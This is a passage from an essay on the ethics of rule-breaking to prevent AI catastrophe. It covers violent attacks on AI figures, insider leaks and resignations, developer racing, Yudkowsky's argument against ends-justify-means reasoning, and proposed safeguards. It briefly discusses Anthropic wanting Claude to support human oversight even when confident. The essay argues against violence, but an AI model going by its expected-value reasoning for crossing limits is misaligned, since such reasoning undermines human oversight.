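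Unlike Walzer's politician, the author never says in the passages reporters quote that killing is wrong, and he treats the danger to himself as proof that he means what he says. If the allegations are true, the risk of prison did not deter him and may have been part of the appeal. But one young man whose mental health is in question is poor evidence of how activists in general reason.

Several other incidents look related but may have had nothing to do with fear of a catastrophe. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car apparently shot at Altman's house, and police booked two people for negligent discharge of a gun. Earlier that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note reading "No data centers". In December, police in South Korea raided the home of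 a man who had told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He was apparently joking after the chatbot frustrated him, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Counting all of these as attempts to save humanity would greatly exaggerate how often people use violence for that reason.

The main campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI, said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted 34 messages on its forum over about two years. None openly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. The Decoder (2026) reports that PauseAI strictly limits itself to nonviolent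 protest, and that the group warned that people with legitimate fears and no peaceful way to express them are more likely to act alone.

A protester who blocks an office door without violence and waits for the police does little lasting harm, and a court decides her punishment. But her reason for blocking the door, that everyone may die, would also seem to justify much worse acts. If the size of the danger alone determines what she may do, she has no obvious limit. PauseAI's rule against violence gives its members a limit, because it applies however great they think the danger is.

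### Insiders

In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers for what it called a "significant breach of trust", saying they had violated policies on sensitive information. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026), a report on an unrelated arrest, mentions this at the end. It gives the company's account and leaves open whether the researchers were trying to warn anyone.

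An employee who thinks his company is endangering the world can also resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic that September. Alberto credits him with helping to make safety concerns mainstream. Resigning need not break any promise, but it leaves one fewer worried person in the company's discussions. Bernard Williams thought that decisions depend heavily on what colleagues are prepared to hear. If he was right, those who remain may find the next risky proposal easier to accept.

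Williams was nevertheless suspicious of the argument for working from within, which he said had "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures for remarkably long periods". Teitgen stayed in Algiers for nearly six months because of this argument. Williams also noticed that much of a resignation's effect comes from people believing it was made on principle. An employee who waits to resign until it would attract the most publicity may therefore impress nobody.

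Leaking has one advantage over the other kinds of rule-breaking discussed here, because other people can check what the leaker gives them. If he misunderstood a test result, experts can say so. But he cannot take the information back, and some of it might help a thief steal a model or a terrorist misuse one. An insider who first shows the evidence to a lawyer or a regulator is less likely to do harm by mistake.

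### An emergency with no last day

Walzer's politician knew that the bombs would go off within twenty-four hours, but there is no agreed way to tell when the danger from AI is over. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. In November he thought a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto reports, and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. As long as one serious rival continues, a developer has the same reason to build the next model as he had to build the last, so an exception he made for an emergency can become his normal practice without his ever deciding that it should.

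He also can't observe whether he has succeeded, whereas Teitgen knew by the end of the afternoon that the gasworks was still standing, and Merleau-Ponty's anxious gambler expected to learn whether he had won. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2050, developers can say that careful engineering prevented it, activists can say that protest did, and sceptics can say that there was never any danger. Some effects are visible. By Williams and Freund's count, eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. To know whether Anthropic has made the world safer, we would have to compare it with a world without Anthropic.

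The stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe can seem to justify breaking a rule. Bernard Williams warned that the victims of such reasoning may find their rights violated "for the sake of an outside chance". With about eight billion people alive, someone who thinks an act has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction can calculate that it saves 8,000 lives on average, and conclude that he may kill a few people to do it.

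But the act might also make extinction more likely. A murder could discredit peaceful campaigners, or lead companies to hide their work from outsiders. If it raises the risk of extinction by two in a million, the same calculation gives an average net loss of 8,000 lives. The murder would certainly kill its victim, but nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell one in a million from two, so the calculation can't show whether the act would help or harm overall.

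Developers work with larger probabilities but face the same problem. A cautious company that stays in the race saves 80 million lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and causes as many deaths if it speeds up the race and raises the risk to 11%. Informed people disagree about which is closer to the truth, and would still disagree if everyone accepted that the stakes were enormous.

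### Yudkowsky's advice to distrust oneself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, made a general argument against such calculations in a 2008 blog post, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He thinks evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they should take power or break rules for the good of their group, because ancestors who believed this did well for themselves. He thinks this leads people to sometimes feel sure that they must do wrong for the greater good when they are unknowingly serving themselves. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and concludes that people should keep to certain rules even when breaking them seems best. He allows that a mind without this flaw might rightly kill one innocent person to save five, but says he does not have such a mind.

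This goes further than Hare, who left each person to judge how far he could trust himself. An invented example shows why feeling certain might be weak evidence of being right. Suppose 100,000 people are frightened enough of AI to consider a serious crime, and for 100 of them, the crime would prevent a disaster. Of those 100, 90 correctly conclude that they should act. Another 1,998 people, 2% of the remaining 99,900, wrongly conclude the same. That makes 2,088 people who feel sure and have what seems to them an excellent argument, but only 90 of them, or about 4%, are right.

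The best objection to Yudkowsky's rules is that people who refuse to break a rule are reasoning with the same flawed minds as people who break it. Fear of prison, loyalty to colleagues and a good salary can all make doing nothing seem wise, and an engineer who keeps quiet about a dangerous model may be deceiving himself as thoroughly as one who leaks. The rules would also restrain some people much more than others. They would discourage an engineer from leaking, because he would be breaking an explicit promise, but not a chief executive from building something that might kill everyone, because that breaks no familiar rule and perhaps no law.

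Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to the chief executive better than his rules do. If the trouble is that people too easily believe in whatever increases their own power, a man whose plan for saving the world requires him to run one of its most valuable companies should be especially suspicious of the plan. The point about refusal is harder to answer, because Yudkowsky's argument depends on people erring more often, or more harmfully, when they break rules than when they keep them. Obedience can be the worse error, as it was for the policemen at Józefów who shot because they were told to. His argument is strong against violence by private individuals, though, since their mistakes kill people and they can nearly always do something else.

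### Four tests

Someone who takes both the danger and this argument seriously can look for safeguards that don't depend on his own judgement at the moment he decides. Four such safeguards follow from the evidence on guilt and repeated wrongdoing, though none of that evidence comes from people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Test | Developer | Activist | Insider | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
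| Fix limits beforehand | Publish what would make the company stop, and who decides | Rule out violence, whatever the stakes | Write down what would make you report or resign | Weak |
| Let an outsider judge necessity | Evaluators who can block a release | Someone outside the movement who is free to say no | A lawyer or regulator | Weak and indirect |
| Accept a cost you do not set | Legal liability, loss of control | Arrest and trial | Loss of the job, perhaps a lawsuit | Mixed |
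| Count past crossings | List every safeguard the company has weakened | List every law broken | List every confidence broken | Moderate for prediction, none for restraint |

The evidence for fixed limits comes mainly from a few men such as Kaliaev and Teitgen, whom historians remember partly because they refused. Anthropic's experience adds a little evidence. The company says its policy pushed it to develop filters against requests that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and it has had that level of protection in place since May 2025. The limits held where the company could afford them and gave way where they were vague or very expensive. Limits are therefore more likely to last if an outsider can easily see when someone has broken them, which is true of "hurt nobody" but not of "stop if the model is too dangerous."

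Anthropic makes a good case for fixed limits when it writes about Claude. It says that firm rules make most sense when errors would be severe or when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, and it wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It compares Claude's situation to that of a person who keeps a promise after circumstances have changed. Anthropic has left itself more room than it gives Claude. It would answer that a company may fall behind if it is the only one to keep its promise. That is a serious reason, but it will be available every time the company considers breaking one.

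Nobody seems to have tested whether an outside judge makes people slower to commit grave wrongs that they think necessary. The evidence that one does is indirect and comes from experiments in which people shade the truth in their own favour. Moral licensing seems, if anything, stronger when others are watching, so the judge has to be able to refuse, not only observe. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. That is valuable, but somebody else would have to judge whether the company needs to build the next model at all. Mowshowitz adds that companies have so far given evaluators less than the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

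The evidence on penalties is mixed because a penalty can deter people from breaking a rule or be something they willingly accept for breaking it. Amodei wants new laws to leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would at least let a court set the amount they owe. Liability would work best for medium-sized disasters, since no court could enforce it after human extinction. To guard against the worst case, the penalty has to come earlier, for instance by taking decisions about future models away from executives who broke a safety rule. Punishing activists is risky because punishment can attract them. Kaliaev looked forward to his execution, and a movement that celebrates its prisoners may encourage more members to risk prison.

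Past offences predict future ones fairly well, so outsiders have reason to count them. Whether people offend less when they count their own offences is unknown, but the count should at least make gradual change easier to see. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from the last six months of that period. Revising a policy is different from breaking it, and some revisions add protections, so the number of versions alone means little. A useful count would record what each version allowed that the first did not, and would compare version 3.4 with the "extreme emergency" wording of 2023.
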